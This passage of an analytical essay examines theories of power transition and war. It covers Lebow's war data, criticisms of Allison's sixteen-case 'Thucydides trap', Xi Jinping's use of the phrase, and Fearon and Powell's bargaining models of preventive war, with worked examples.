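Lebow compiled his own data set of wars between states from 1648 to 2008 that killed more than 1,000 people and involved at least one great, dominant or rising power. Of roughly 150 wars, 94 met these criteria. He used historians' accounts to decide who started each war and why. Because some kinds of state were much more common than others, he also counted the years that states spent in each category.

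| Type of state | Years in category | Wars started | Wars started per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 247 | 24 | 9.7 |
| Rising | 643 | 29 | 4.5 |
| Other great powers | 1,259 | 49 | 3.9 |

The last column is simple division. Lebow concludes that dominant and rising powers are the most aggressive, but the figures support this only for dominant powers. Elsewhere in the article he attributes just 16 wars to rising powers, which would make them more peaceful than ordinary great powers. With either count, the figures are evidence against Organski's premise that the dominant state has no reason to start a war. Power transition scholars can fairly reply that Organski confined his argument to the industrial age. France accounts for 156 of the 247 dominant years, all of them before 1815 and most of them before that age.

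Lebow also finds that rising and dominant powers fought each other only twice, when England joined France against Spain in 1648 and when China fought the United States in Korea in 1950. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because of how Lebow defines his categories. He lists no dominant power between 1815 and 1917, so no war in that century could have counted. He also stops calling a state "rising" once others accept it as a great power, which for Germany was in 1871, but Organski's typical challenger is already a great power and wants to be first. By Lebow's definitions, the German challenge to Britain before 1914 isn't a contest between a rising and a dominant power.

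His findings on motive are harder to dismiss. Some wars had more than one motive, so there are 107 in total:

| Motive | Number | Share of all motives |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, or rank among states | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

Leaving out the earlier centuries does not change the result much. Standing was a motive in 38 of the 55 wars of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, or 69 percent. The codings depend on Lebow's judgement, and he had a theory about standing to defend, but he says he favoured other motives in doubtful cases. For the First World War he gave security equal weight even though he thought standing mattered more.

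Lebow takes these numbers as evidence against power transition theory, but I think he is wrong about at least one part of it. *The War Ledger* quotes Organski's description of challengers as seeking "a place to which they feel their increasing power entitles them", which is very close to what Lebow means by standing. His data are a problem for theories in which states fight mainly out of fear, but they are compatible with Organski's account of dissatisfaction. The data cannot show whether parity makes a dissatisfied state more likely to go to war, because they cover only wars and so allow no comparison with dissatisfied states that stayed at peace.

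Lebow and the statisticians partly agree about the largest wars. Lebow identifies nine "systemic" wars since 1648, which drew in most of the great powers, and he attributes the initiator's defeat in six of them to miscalculated escalation. Typically, the initiator attacked a weaker state and did not expect others to intervene. Kim and Morrow likewise argue that no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. They think a power transition can produce a small war, which grows only if alliances and linked disputes draw in the other great powers. In 1914 the small war was Austria's attack on Serbia, and those two states were nowhere near parity.

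## The Thucydides trap and its sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, has done the most to popularize these ideas. His "Thucydides trap" is the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. He named it after the Athenian general who wrote a history of the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BCE). As evidence, he cites sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century, twelve of which ended in war. Classicists dispute his reading of Thucydides, and political scientists dispute most aspects of his count.

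### What Thucydides wrote

The term "Thucydides trap" refers to a sentence in book 1, chapter 23 of Thucydides's *History*. Thucydides distinguishes the complaints each side made openly from the real cause of the war, which he thought was the least discussed. In Richard Crawley's Victorian translation, the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta "made war inevitable".

The Greek verb means to compel. *The Strategist*'s *The Thucydides Trap … or a trap for young players* (2017) prints Crawley's version beside two others. Benjamin Jowett wrote that the growth of Athens terrified the Spartans and "forced them into war", and Thomas Hobbes that it "necessitated the war". The choice of word matters because an inevitable war would have come whatever people decided, whereas fear compels people through their own decisions, and they might have judged the danger differently. The classicist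 J. D. Noonan, in *Thucydides 1.23.6* (1992), reads the sentence as saying that the Greeks in general were compelled, including both powers and their allies, while most translators have only the Spartans. On the usual reading, fear drove the established power to war, which fits Gilpin's declining leader better than Organski's challenger.

Thucydides then describes in detail how the war grew out of a quarrel between two lesser cities, Corinth, Sparta's ally, and Corcyra, which became an ally of Athens. Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, stresses that both great powers felt their honour was at stake in defending their allies, and that the assemblies in Athens and Sparta argued at length over whether to fight. Athenian envoys at Sparta explained that their city had acquired its empire first out of fear, then for honour and later for self-interest as well.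 A guide to Thucydides from History & Policy, a network of British historians, concludes that he studied decisions, characters, underlying structures and chance, and offered no single principle. But it grants that he expected events to recur in roughly similar form, so Allison is not wrong to look for a pattern.

One later passage supports Allison more directly. Thucydides writes that the Spartans voted for war less because their allies had persuaded them than because they feared the growth of Athenian power, "seeing most of Hellas already subject to them". The quoted words also support James Lee's rival interpretation, which Chan cites, that Sparta feared Athens's policy of imperial expansion rather than its strength. Athens had made other Greek cities pay tribute, whereas China's rise has come mainly from growth at home. If Lee is right, a rising power that doesn't build an empire has less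 reason to expect other states to react as Sparta did.

The capability gap between Athens and Sparta may have stopped changing before war broke out in 431. No one can measure their capabilities year by year, and Chan points out that modern readers can only infer a shift from what the participants said. The historian Donald Kagan argued in *The Outbreak of the Peloponnesian War* (1969) that Athenian power had not grown in the decade before the crisis began.

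### How Allison chose the cases

Allison published his count in a 2015 essay and developed it in the book *Destined for War* (2017). The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from the project he led at Harvard's Belfer Center, gives a short history of each case.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| Early 16th century | France | Habsburgs | War |
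| 16th and 17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War |
| Early 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | War |
| Mid to late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | War |
| Late 17th to mid 18th century | France | Britain | War |
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Britain | France | War |
| Mid 19th century | France and Britain | Russia | War |
| Mid 19th century | France | Germany | War |
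| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | War |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | War |
| Mid 20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | War |
| Mid 20th century | United States | Japan | War |
| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s to present | Britain and France | Germany | No war |

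The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes how the researchers compiled the list. They read broad histories, including those by Paul Kennedy and A. J. P. Taylor, and works of political science such as Gilpin's, and noted every rivalry that these writers described as between a major ruling power and a rising one. Where historians disagreed, they followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. They counted a state as a ruling power even if it dominated only one region or domain, such as the seas, and counted a conflict as a war if it caused at least 1,000 deaths a year. They set no numerical threshold for "rising" or "ruling" because they found no agreed measure of national power, and they regard both a power's rise and the fear it causes as part of the explanation.

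Allison does not claim that war is inevitable. In the 2015 essay, he wrote that the parties who escaped war did so through "huge, painful adjustments" by both the challenger and the challenged. In May 2026 he told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that it would be wrong to call a war between the United States and China inevitable, but that it "would not be wrong to say war is likely" (CNA's *Xi's 'Thucydides' Trap' warning during summit with Trump revives debate*). Even the claim that war is likely needs support from the cases.

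### What twelve wars in sixteen can show

Twelve of the sixteen cases, or 75 percent, ended in war. If the cases were a random sample from a large number of similar rivalries, the true rate of war could be anywhere from about 51 to 90 percent. That range is the 95 percent margin of error given by the Wilson method, a standard calculation for proportions.

Allison's researchers say they tried to include every case since 1500, rather than a random sample, to avoid selection bias. But even if the list is complete, the share of past cases that ended in war is not the probability that the next one will, because conditions change. Six of the seven cases that began before 1815 ended in war, compared with six of the nine later ones, and neither of the two since 1945 did. The cases also overlap. Germany is the rising power in four of them, and the Second World War accounts for two of the twelve wars.

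A more basic problem is that the list has no comparison group. Some of these rivalries lasted for generations, giving the two sides many chances to fight. A pair of states with a constant 3 percent chance of war each year would have a 75 percent chance of at least one war in 45 years, even if neither was rising. To show that a rise adds to the danger, Allison would need to compare his cases with the rate of war among similar great powers whose relative positions were stable. Researchers had at least attempted such a comparison in the large-sample studies of the preceding decades.

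In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, the political scientist Richard Hanania (2021) identifies unclear definitions, selection bias and omitted variables as the project's main faults. He also notes that Allison anticipated some of this criticism and concedes that his work might not survive statistical scrutiny. An appendix to *Destined for War* lists seven "straw men", including the complaint that the sixteen cases are too few for statistical use. Allison's concession is a fair defence of studying the sixteen histories for insight into how rivalries become dangerous, but it does not justify calling a war likely because twelve of the sixteen ended in one.

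### Recoding the disputed cases

Portugal and Spain fought the War of the Castilian Succession (1475–79), which decided whether Castile would remain united with Aragon, the union from which Spain's power grew. The Case File nonetheless lists the rivalry as peaceful, on the grounds that Portugal was trying to win Castile as an inheritance and did not act out of fear of a rising Spain. This may well be right, but it adds motive to the test, whereas the project's definition of war refers only to deaths. If the researchers considered motive in every case, some of the twelve wars would be in doubt too. Bismarck, for example, wanted a war with France to bring the southern German states into a united Germany, though the French did fear Prussia's growth.

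The Soviet Union's GDP never came close to America's, and neither did Japan's in 1941. Requiring approximate parity would exclude both the Soviet case, which stayed peaceful, and the Japanese case, which led to war. Allison includes them because a power can threaten to displace another without being its equal, and many Americans in the 1950s and 1960s expected the Soviet economy to overtake theirs.

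The last case is Germany after reunification, with Britain and France as the ruling powers. Chan finds it strange to call them that as late as the 1990s. Both were also Germany's allies, and the United States guaranteed the security of all three. It is hard to see why the list includes this case but leaves out Japan's economic rise past Britain, France and Germany.

Chan lists nine such peaceful overtakings that Allison left out. Germany overtook Russia economically, Japan overtook Britain, France and Germany, and China has since overtaken all five. He also lists wars that Allison omitted, including the Opium Wars, which Western powers fought against a declining China, and the Spanish-American War of 1898. Jack Levy, a specialist on the causes of war, calls France's displacement of Spain as Europe's leading power by 1648 a clear transition (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *H-Diplo*).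 It involved a long war but has no entry of its own in Allison's list.

| Change to the list | Wars | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Count the war of 1475–79 | 13 | 16 | 81% |
| Treat the Second World War as one case | 11 | 15 | 73% |
| Drop the Soviet Union and Japan (1941) | 11 | 14 | 79% |
| Drop Germany since the 1990s | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| Add the Opium Wars, the Spanish-American War and France against Spain | 15 | 19 | 79% |
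| Add Chan's nine peaceful overtakings | 12 | 25 | 48% |

Arguments over individual cases hardly change the total, and several of them would raise it. The result depends mostly on whether a peaceful economic overtaking counts as a case. Allison could object that Japan was never trying to take Britain's place in the 1960s, so the two had nothing to fight over. But that would limit the list to rivalries in which the rising power was already threatening, which makes it much less surprising that most of them ended in war.

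The method of compiling the list probably also inflates the share of rivalries that ended in war. General histories devote more space to rivalries that led to great wars than to those that faded away, so researchers who use them to find cases can miss many peaceful ones, even if they follow the books faithfully.

### Which power ruled, and what caused the war

In the list, the Habsburgs are the rising power against France until 1559 and the ruling power against the Ottomans from 1526. Both descriptions are defensible, because the Habsburgs were gaining on France while the Ottomans were gaining on the Habsburgs. But when most large states are rising relative to one neighbour and declining relative to another, a historian can find a rising and a ruling power in almost any war between them.

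The same ambiguity affects the First World War, which the list presents mainly as Germany's challenge to Britain. The Case File adds a second rivalry, in which Germany feared being overtaken by a fast-growing Russia. Recoding the case around this rivalry would leave the count at twelve, but Germany would become an example of a state that pushed for war while expecting to decline, rather than a challenger that attacked the leader.

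The war between France and the Habsburgs is one of the better cases for the trap, because there is direct evidence of fear. Before the election of 1519 that made Charles of Spain Holy Roman Emperor, Francis I of France said that a victory for Charles could do him "immeasurable harm". Afterwards he urged his allies to invade Habsburg lands. But the two kings also had competing claims to Navarre, Burgundy and Milan, and France had been fighting Spain in Italy, on and off, since the 1490s, so the rise of Charles can't be the whole reason for the war, though it plausibly made war more likely or more dangerous.

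Chan's general objection is that Allison relates war to a single cause without checking for others. He suggests that a power shift is most dangerous between neighbours with a long rivalry, an arms race and opposing sets of allies. If those conditions produce wars by themselves, and historians notice power shifts mainly where those conditions exist, Allison may be attributing their effects to the shift. Chan also says that Allison never explains how a change in relative power alters what officials think and do. This is a little harsh, since fear and wounded pride appear throughout the case histories, but Allison does not say when fear leads to war and when it leads to concessions.

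Levy agrees with Chan that power transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war between great powers. He adds that they could still be important, because a transition could make war much more likely. Examples of peaceful transitions, and of wars without transitions, therefore refute only the claim that transitions make war inevitable, which Allison does not make.

Power transition theorists have a different complaint. DiCicco and colleagues report that Tadeusz Kugler, one of the contributors, accuses Allison of rebranding nearly seventy years of research. DiCicco thinks the older theory is more sophisticated and that Allison's project owes it more than Allison acknowledges. Allison's account leaves out the rising state's dissatisfaction with the existing order. He therefore has to explain Britain's peaceful accommodation of the United States as an exception. Levy argues that the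 case does not count against Organski's theory, because the United States plausibly wanted only a larger share of the existing order's benefits.

### Evidence from East Asia

Most of the sixteen cases are European. Japan is the only rising power from East Asia, and China appears only once, as one of the two powers that Japan defeated. David Kang and Xinru Ma, who study the region's international relations, think this focus on Europe has distorted the whole debate. In *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), they examine about fifteen centuries of East Asian history and find that almost every change of regime before the twentieth century began with an internal challenge, such as a rebellion. The region was stable for long periods even though China was far stronger than its neighbours. Kang and Ma attribute this stability to a shared understanding of each country's rank.

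Their evidence is a strong objection to presenting the trap as a general law of history, though not to Organski's view of preponderance. It can't show how often transitions lead to war, because one state dominated the region for most of its history and transitions were few. The Manchu conquest of China in the seventeenth century is at least a partial exception. A Chinese rebel army had already taken Beijing, but the Manchus, a rising neighbour, then founded the new dynasty. That war is also missing from Allison's list, although he set out to find every case since 1500.

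### Xi Jinping and the uses of the phrase

Xi has spoken of the trap to American audiences for more than a decade. On a visit to the United States in 2015, he said that no such trap existed, but that great powers could create such traps for themselves through strategic miscalculation. When he met Joe Biden in Peru in 2024, he said that the trap was not historically inevitable and that any attempt to contain China would fail. *Çin-ABD rekabetinde savaşla sonlanan "Tukidides Tuzağı" kavramı öne çıktı*, published by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, collects these remarks.

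In Beijing on 14 May 2026, Xi opened his talks with Trump by asking whether their two countries could overcome the Thucydides trap and establish "a new paradigm for relations between great powers". He then announced that they had agreed on a relationship of "constructive strategic stability" to guide them for three years and beyond. At the White House arrival ceremony in September, he said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." Gerui Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, considers this the most consequential line of the visit. According to Anadolu Ajansı, Xi also told Trump that competition should stay healthy and within limits, and that their armed forces should talk regularly and improve their crisis communications.

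Ryan Swan, a researcher in Bonn whom the agency quotes, thinks that Beijing uses the phrase to present itself as a responsible great power and treats the trap as an avoidable threat rather than a forecast. A commentary in the American magazine *National Review* is more critical, arguing that the phrase gives China prestige and helps its influence campaign. Both views could be true. Calling the relationship a Thucydides trap implies that China is already a candidate for first place, which it is not on several measures of capability.

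The phrase also suggests who should change course. If the danger comes from the ruling power's fear of a rival's growth, the natural remedy is for the ruling power to accommodate the rival. Chan draws roughly that conclusion in his book on the trap. Ja Ian Chong, reviewing it in the *H-Diplo* roundtable, says that Chan would have Washington reduce its support for Taiwan and accept Chinese claims in the South and East China Seas. But if the danger comes from how the rising power uses its strength, as Lee thinks it did in Greece, then the rising power should show restraint. A government can avoid discussing its own policies by speaking only of structural pressure.

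Allison wants the phrase to help prevent war. If American and Chinese leaders let structural factors drive them to war, he wrote in 2015, they will not be able to hide behind a "cloak of inevitability" (Progressive Policy Institute's *The Thucydides Trap, Updated* (2016)). In the public statements quoted here, he and Xi both use the trap as a warning, and the steps Xi proposed in Washington would be sensible whether or not the theory is correct. Chan worries that the warning could become self-fulfilling. Officials who think war is probable may arm faster and treat concessions as wasted, and their rivals will respond in kind.

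Thucydides recorded an early example of such reasoning. In his account, when Sparta sent its final demands, Pericles told the Athenian assembly that war was inevitable and that the more willingly they accepted it, the less eager their enemies would be to attack. The Athenians took his advice and rejected the demands, and within months the Spartans invaded.

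## Why a shift in power can make bargaining fail

The war between Athens and Sparta lasted from 431 to 404 BCE, with a few years of uneasy truce. Both cities would have been better off agreeing to the final terms in 431 instead of fighting. Neither could know those terms in advance, but both knew that fighting would be expensive. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that the central puzzle about war is why governments don't find a settlement that avoids the costs if they can foresee them.

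Fearon argues that the standard explanations for war do not show why states fight when a settlement would do them less harm. Anarchy means that nothing stops a state from attacking, but it does not explain why a state would choose to attack rather than settle. The usual argument for preventive war does not explain this either, because a rising state that wants to avoid attack while it is weak has good reason to offer concessions that would make an attack pointless. Organski also gave no general reason why such a deal should fail.

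### The bargaining range

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each side, so neither will accept less than $30. Any division that gives the first state between $30 and $70 leaves both better off than fighting, and these divisions are the bargaining range.

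More generally, if a state has a probability p of winning, and war would cost it a and its rival b (as shares of what is at stake), the range runs from p − a to p + b, a width of a + b. If the first state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent, the range in the example moves to between $60 and $100, but its width does not change. The balance of power therefore affects who gets what, but by itself it does not make war more or less likely, whether the two sides are equal or very unequal.

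This result requires that the two sides can divide the stakes, that they know there is one true probability of victory, and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling. Fearon thinks few leaders have been such gamblers, with Hitler as a possible exception. Even when these conditions hold, he sees two ways rational governments can end up at war. One is private information about strength or resolve, which each side has reasons to misrepresent. The other is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because both sides know that one of them will later gain from breaking it.

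### Promises that a stronger state would break

A rising state could promise its rival a generous share of the benefits for many years, but no court can enforce that promise. Once the rising state is stronger, it can demand more, and the declining state will concede rather than fight a war it would probably lose. Both sides can foresee this, so the declining state has little reason to rely on the promise today.

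In Fearon's account, a shift in power can lead to war even when two states agree about how strong each of them is, understand each other's motives perfectly, and know that both would like to avoid a war. The declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would still not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have considerable leverage over a country that depended on oil.

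The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not fall and it would have no need to attack now. It cannot do this, because next year it will be better off accepting those terms than fighting.

Before the First World War, Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary's internal stability. Russia had reason to promise restraint if doing so would remove their motive to attack. Fearon thinks such a deal would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy because Austria would have had to accept it. He claims only that this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war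 by itself.

### The condition for preventive war

A simple model shows how large a shift must be to make bargaining fail. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, and next year with probability p − s. A benefit next year is worth only d times as much as the same benefit today, so receiving 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − d). War imposes a one-time loss of c on the declining state, and the winner keeps the whole benefit permanently.

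If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

p/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole of this year's benefit, which is 1. Next year the rising state will offer just enough to prevent a war, which is whatever the declining state could then get by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + d × [(p − s)/(1 − d) − c].

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Rearranging the terms gives

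ds/(1 − d) > 1 − p + (1 − d)c.

This is Fearon's condition, written in terms of the declining state's chances instead of the rising state's. The left side is what the declining state loses by letting its odds get worse. On the right, 1 − p is the most that this year's concessions can give it beyond what it would expect from fighting, and (1 − d)c is what it saves by delaying the cost of war for a year.

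If p = 0.6, d = 0.9 and c = 1, war now is worth 0.6/0.1 − 1 = 5 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will drop to 0.3 within a year, war next year will be worth only 2, and peace now is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The declining state therefore attacks, even though the rising state would give up everything it can this year.

Now suppose the chance of winning falls by 0.05 a year and reaches 0.3 after six years. War next year will be worth 4.5, so peace can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5, or 5.05, which is slightly better than fighting now. A bargain exists in every later year too.

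| Year | Declining state's chance of winning | Value of attacking | Most that peace can offer | Share of the year's benefit needed to prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 5.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.15 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 3.5 | 3.70 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 2.5 | 2.80 | 0.70 |
| 7 and after | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.80 | 0.20 |

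The total shift is the same in both cases, but the slow one can be peaceful because the rising state spreads its concessions over time. As the last column shows, the declining state gets nearly everything at first, as compensation for losses still to come, and its share collapses once the shift is over. A rising state should therefore be most accommodating while most of its growth lies ahead, which is roughly what Duan describes.

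### What the danger depends on

With these numbers, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than about 0.056 in the coming year. The slow shift in the table is just below this limit, but it would lead to war if the declining state were more patient. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the limit to about 0.024. Patience makes war more likely here because a patient government cares more about the many years in which it will be weak. In other settings, patience often helps people cooperate because they care about keeping a good relationship going.

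A strong declining state is also easier to provoke than a weak one. If its chance of winning is 0.95, a fall of only 0.017 is enough to provoke it, because it already expects nearly everything from a war and the rising state can offer little more. This supports Gilpin's view of the years before parity over Organski's. But parity could still be the dangerous period if a rival's growth barely changes the odds while the leader is far ahead and changes them quickly once the two are close.

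The figure of 2.8 assumes that the rising state bargains well enough to get everything the two sides save by avoiding a war next year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a more general limit: a state cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could get by fighting. Suppose that war would also cost the rising state 1. Next year it could get 0.7/0.1 − 1, or 6, by fighting. The total benefit is worth 10, so it can credibly leave 4 to the declining state. Peace now is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4, or 4.6, to the declining state. This is still less than 5, so the fast shift leads to war however the two sides bargain. But the largest shift that can be peaceful rises from 0.056 to about 0.256. For shifts between those values, the outcome depends on how the two sides divide the gains from peace.

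Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the increase in what the rising state can secure by force is larger than the surplus from avoiding war. In the example, the rising state can secure 3 now and 6 next year, which is worth 5.4 today, so the increase is 2.4. The two states could get 3 and 5 by fighting now, out of a total of 10, so the surplus is only 2 and bargaining fails. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite Powell's work when they consider whether the prospect of an American lead in AI could provoke preventive action.

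A higher cost of war widens the surplus. With the fast shift in the example, a cost of 5 or more would remove the declining state's reason to attack, which is why nuclear weapons may change the argument. (At costs above 3, the declining state would rather give up everything next year than fight, so the formula no longer applies and one has to compare the payoffs directly.)

Powell argues that preemptive war has the same structure. Suppose that each of two states would win 60 percent of the time if it struck first, and that each would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of what is at stake by fighting. Each needs at least 55 percent to refrain from attacking, and no division can give both of them that share. A state that chooses to talk lets its rival strike first, so the balance of power immediately shifts against it. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war on its own. European leaders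 in July 1914 strongly believed that striking first was an advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In the model, the rising state cannot borrow against its future. To prevent an attack in the fast case, it has to provide 5 in total. It can credibly offer 1.8 from next year onwards, so it needs to provide 3.2 this year, but there is only 1 to divide. It could easily cover the missing 2.2 from its own benefits from next year onwards, which are worth 7.2 today. A loan from a third country would close the gap if the rising state gave the money to the declining state at once and could not take it back. The lender would then have to collect from a state that had become much stronger, though it might have means that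 the declining state lacks, such as refusing further credit. The sums would also be enormous, since 3.2 is more than three years' worth of everything in dispute.

The model also takes the shift as given. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why the rising state does not agree to become less strong. In his two-period model, states can bargain over military resources as well as territory, and war never occurs, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. In the example above, the rising state could avoid war by spreading its gain over six years. It should prefer this to war, because a deal that leaves the declining state with 5 also leaves the rising state with 5, compared with the 3 it would expect from a war now.

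States do sometimes bargain over power in this way. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962 before they could change the balance, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of weapons. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" similarly. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it. Chadefaux also cites the French prime minister's order on 30 July 1914 to withdraw troops ten kilometres from the German border. Germany declared war four days later, so such a concession does not guarantee peace, especially when it affects only a small part of the balance.

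Chadefaux accepts that third parties, domestic politics and the difficulty of trading one source of power for another can make such agreements too costly. The last problem is probably the most serious for the shifts that interested Organski. Troops and missiles are fairly easy to move and count, but a country can't easily transfer its industrial growth to another, and few governments would promise to hold back growth that makes their people richer.

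A third assumption is that war settles the division permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting removes the commitment problem unless the war destroys one of the states. A defeated country can recover, and the victor may face the same rising rival again.

This objection matters less for the example than one might expect. Suppose the winner takes everything for a limited number of years, after which both states return to the position the shift would have given them without a war. With the fast shift, attacking is still better than peace if the result lasts six years or more. Germany's defeat in 1918 held for about twenty years, and if the result lasted that long, war would be worth about 4.5, not much less than 5. The objection is stronger for a limited strike that only delays a rival by a year or two.

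States also contain factions with competing interests. Powell shows that if winning a war would improve a government's chances of staying in power, it may reject a settlement that would benefit the country. Its domestic opponents might prefer to offer it a share of the gains from peace in return for settling, but they cannot credibly promise to deliver that share once they are in office. This is also a commitment problem, but it comes from a shift in power between domestic factions and can arise even if the two countries' relative strength stays the same.

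### Bargaining over sources of power

So far the shift in power has come from outside the negotiations, for instance from economic growth. But states often bargain over sources of power, such as a mountain pass or an industrial region. A concession then weakens the state that makes it and invites further demands. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. One of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns did not trust him to stop there.

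Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that states can usually bargain over such objects without going to war. In his model, two states divide territory in successive periods, and each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. If small transfers change those chances only slightly, war never occurs. Instead, one state takes territory in slices so thin that the other always finds giving way at least as good as fighting.

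Suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that they start with half each, and that d = 0.9 and c = 1 as before. War is worth 0.5/0.1 − 1, or 4, to the state on the defensive. If it gives up one percent of the territory, it gets 0.49 this year and can still fight next year, when war would be worth 3.9, or 3.51 today. The total is again 4, so it gives way. The same holds for each further one percent. After forty years it has only a tenth of the territory left. War is then worth nothing to it, and its rival can demand the rest.

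Fearon finds that if extra territory adds little to a state's chances in war, concessions lead towards a stable and fairly equal division. If it adds a lot, the larger state eventually absorbs all or nearly all of the smaller one. Even when the smaller state disappears, the bargaining is efficient in the economist's sense, because nothing is wasted on fighting.

War becomes possible when even the smallest feasible transfer makes the receiving state's chance of winning a war jump. A ridge or river crossing, for example, may be impossible to divide, and whoever gets it can then demand much more. In Fearon's model even a tiny jump can be enough if the states are very patient, but Powell points out that this is partly because the model treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes trivial beside an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fraction f of all later benefits,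 and the state that is content with the existing division makes the offers, the jump has to be at least f/(1 − f). A war that destroyed a fifth of the benefits would require a jump of 0.25, and few river crossings would change the chance of winning that much.

Powell uses Czechoslovakia in 1938 as an example of a stake that also gave power to whoever held it. He also argues that the war that followed a year later does not fit the idea that states fight only because they lack information. Britain made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede, and it prepared to fight. But Hitler still hoped in late August that Britain would stay out, so uncertainty may well have affected when the war began, if not whether it did.

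### Stakes that seem indivisible

Some disputes look impossible to settle because the two sides cannot split what they want. Only one prince can take a throne, and rival communities may believe that a holy site cannot be shared. Fearon allowed that this could be a third explanation for war, but he doubted that it was often the real one. States can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, and they could in principle take turns. He mentioned the Franco-Prussian War, which grew out of a dispute over who should be king of Spain. Convention and domestic politics, rather than the nature of the crown, kept the candidates from taking turns.

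Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose a throne is worth 100, one side would win a war for it 60 percent of the time, and the war would destroy 20 percent of its value. Fighting is then worth 48 to the stronger side and 32 to the weaker. Drawing lots with the same odds would be worth 60 and 40, so both sides would prefer the draw. But the loser of the draw gets nothing by accepting the result, and can still expect 32 or 48 from a war. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

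The argument is sound for rational states that care only about the outcome. It is less convincing for holy places, because a government that announced it would stake one on a lottery might be forced from power. Even so, the argument suggests that a mediator may help more by finding a way to make the loser accept the result than by finding a cleverer way to divide the object.

### When peace itself is expensive

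Powell also describes a commitment problem that can arise without a large or rapid shift in power. Most bargaining models include the resources lost in fighting but leave out those spent on being ready to fight. Suppose two very patient states together spend 15 percent of their resources every year on deterring each other, and a war would permanently destroy 10 percent of their resources. At least one of them would prefer to fight, because the winner could stop spending on deterrence. Both would be better off if they disarmed together, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed.

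President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to ask whether it had a duty to future generations to begin the war at the best moment. He appears to have believed that deterrence would work, but he worried about how long the country could afford it.

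## Hidden information and misjudged trajectories

A commitment problem can lead to war even between two governments that know everything about each other. Fearon's other explanation for war is that governments have private information about their weapons, their plans and how much they would sacrifice over an issue, and often gain by misstating all of these, so a rival has to guess how much it can safely demand.

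### A demand that is worth the risk

In the earlier example, two states were dividing $100 and had even odds in a war. Now the first state doesn't know whether fighting would cost its rival $10 or $30. If the cost is $10, the rival expects $40 from fighting and will refuse anything less. If it is $30, the rival expects only $20. The first state can therefore ask for $60, which the rival would accept in either case, or $80, which it would accept only if its cost is $30. If the rival refuses, the two states fight, which is still worth $30 to the first state.

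Suppose the first state thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival is reluctant. The larger demand is then worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30, or $65, which is better than a safe $60. A sensible government therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a 30 percent chance of war.

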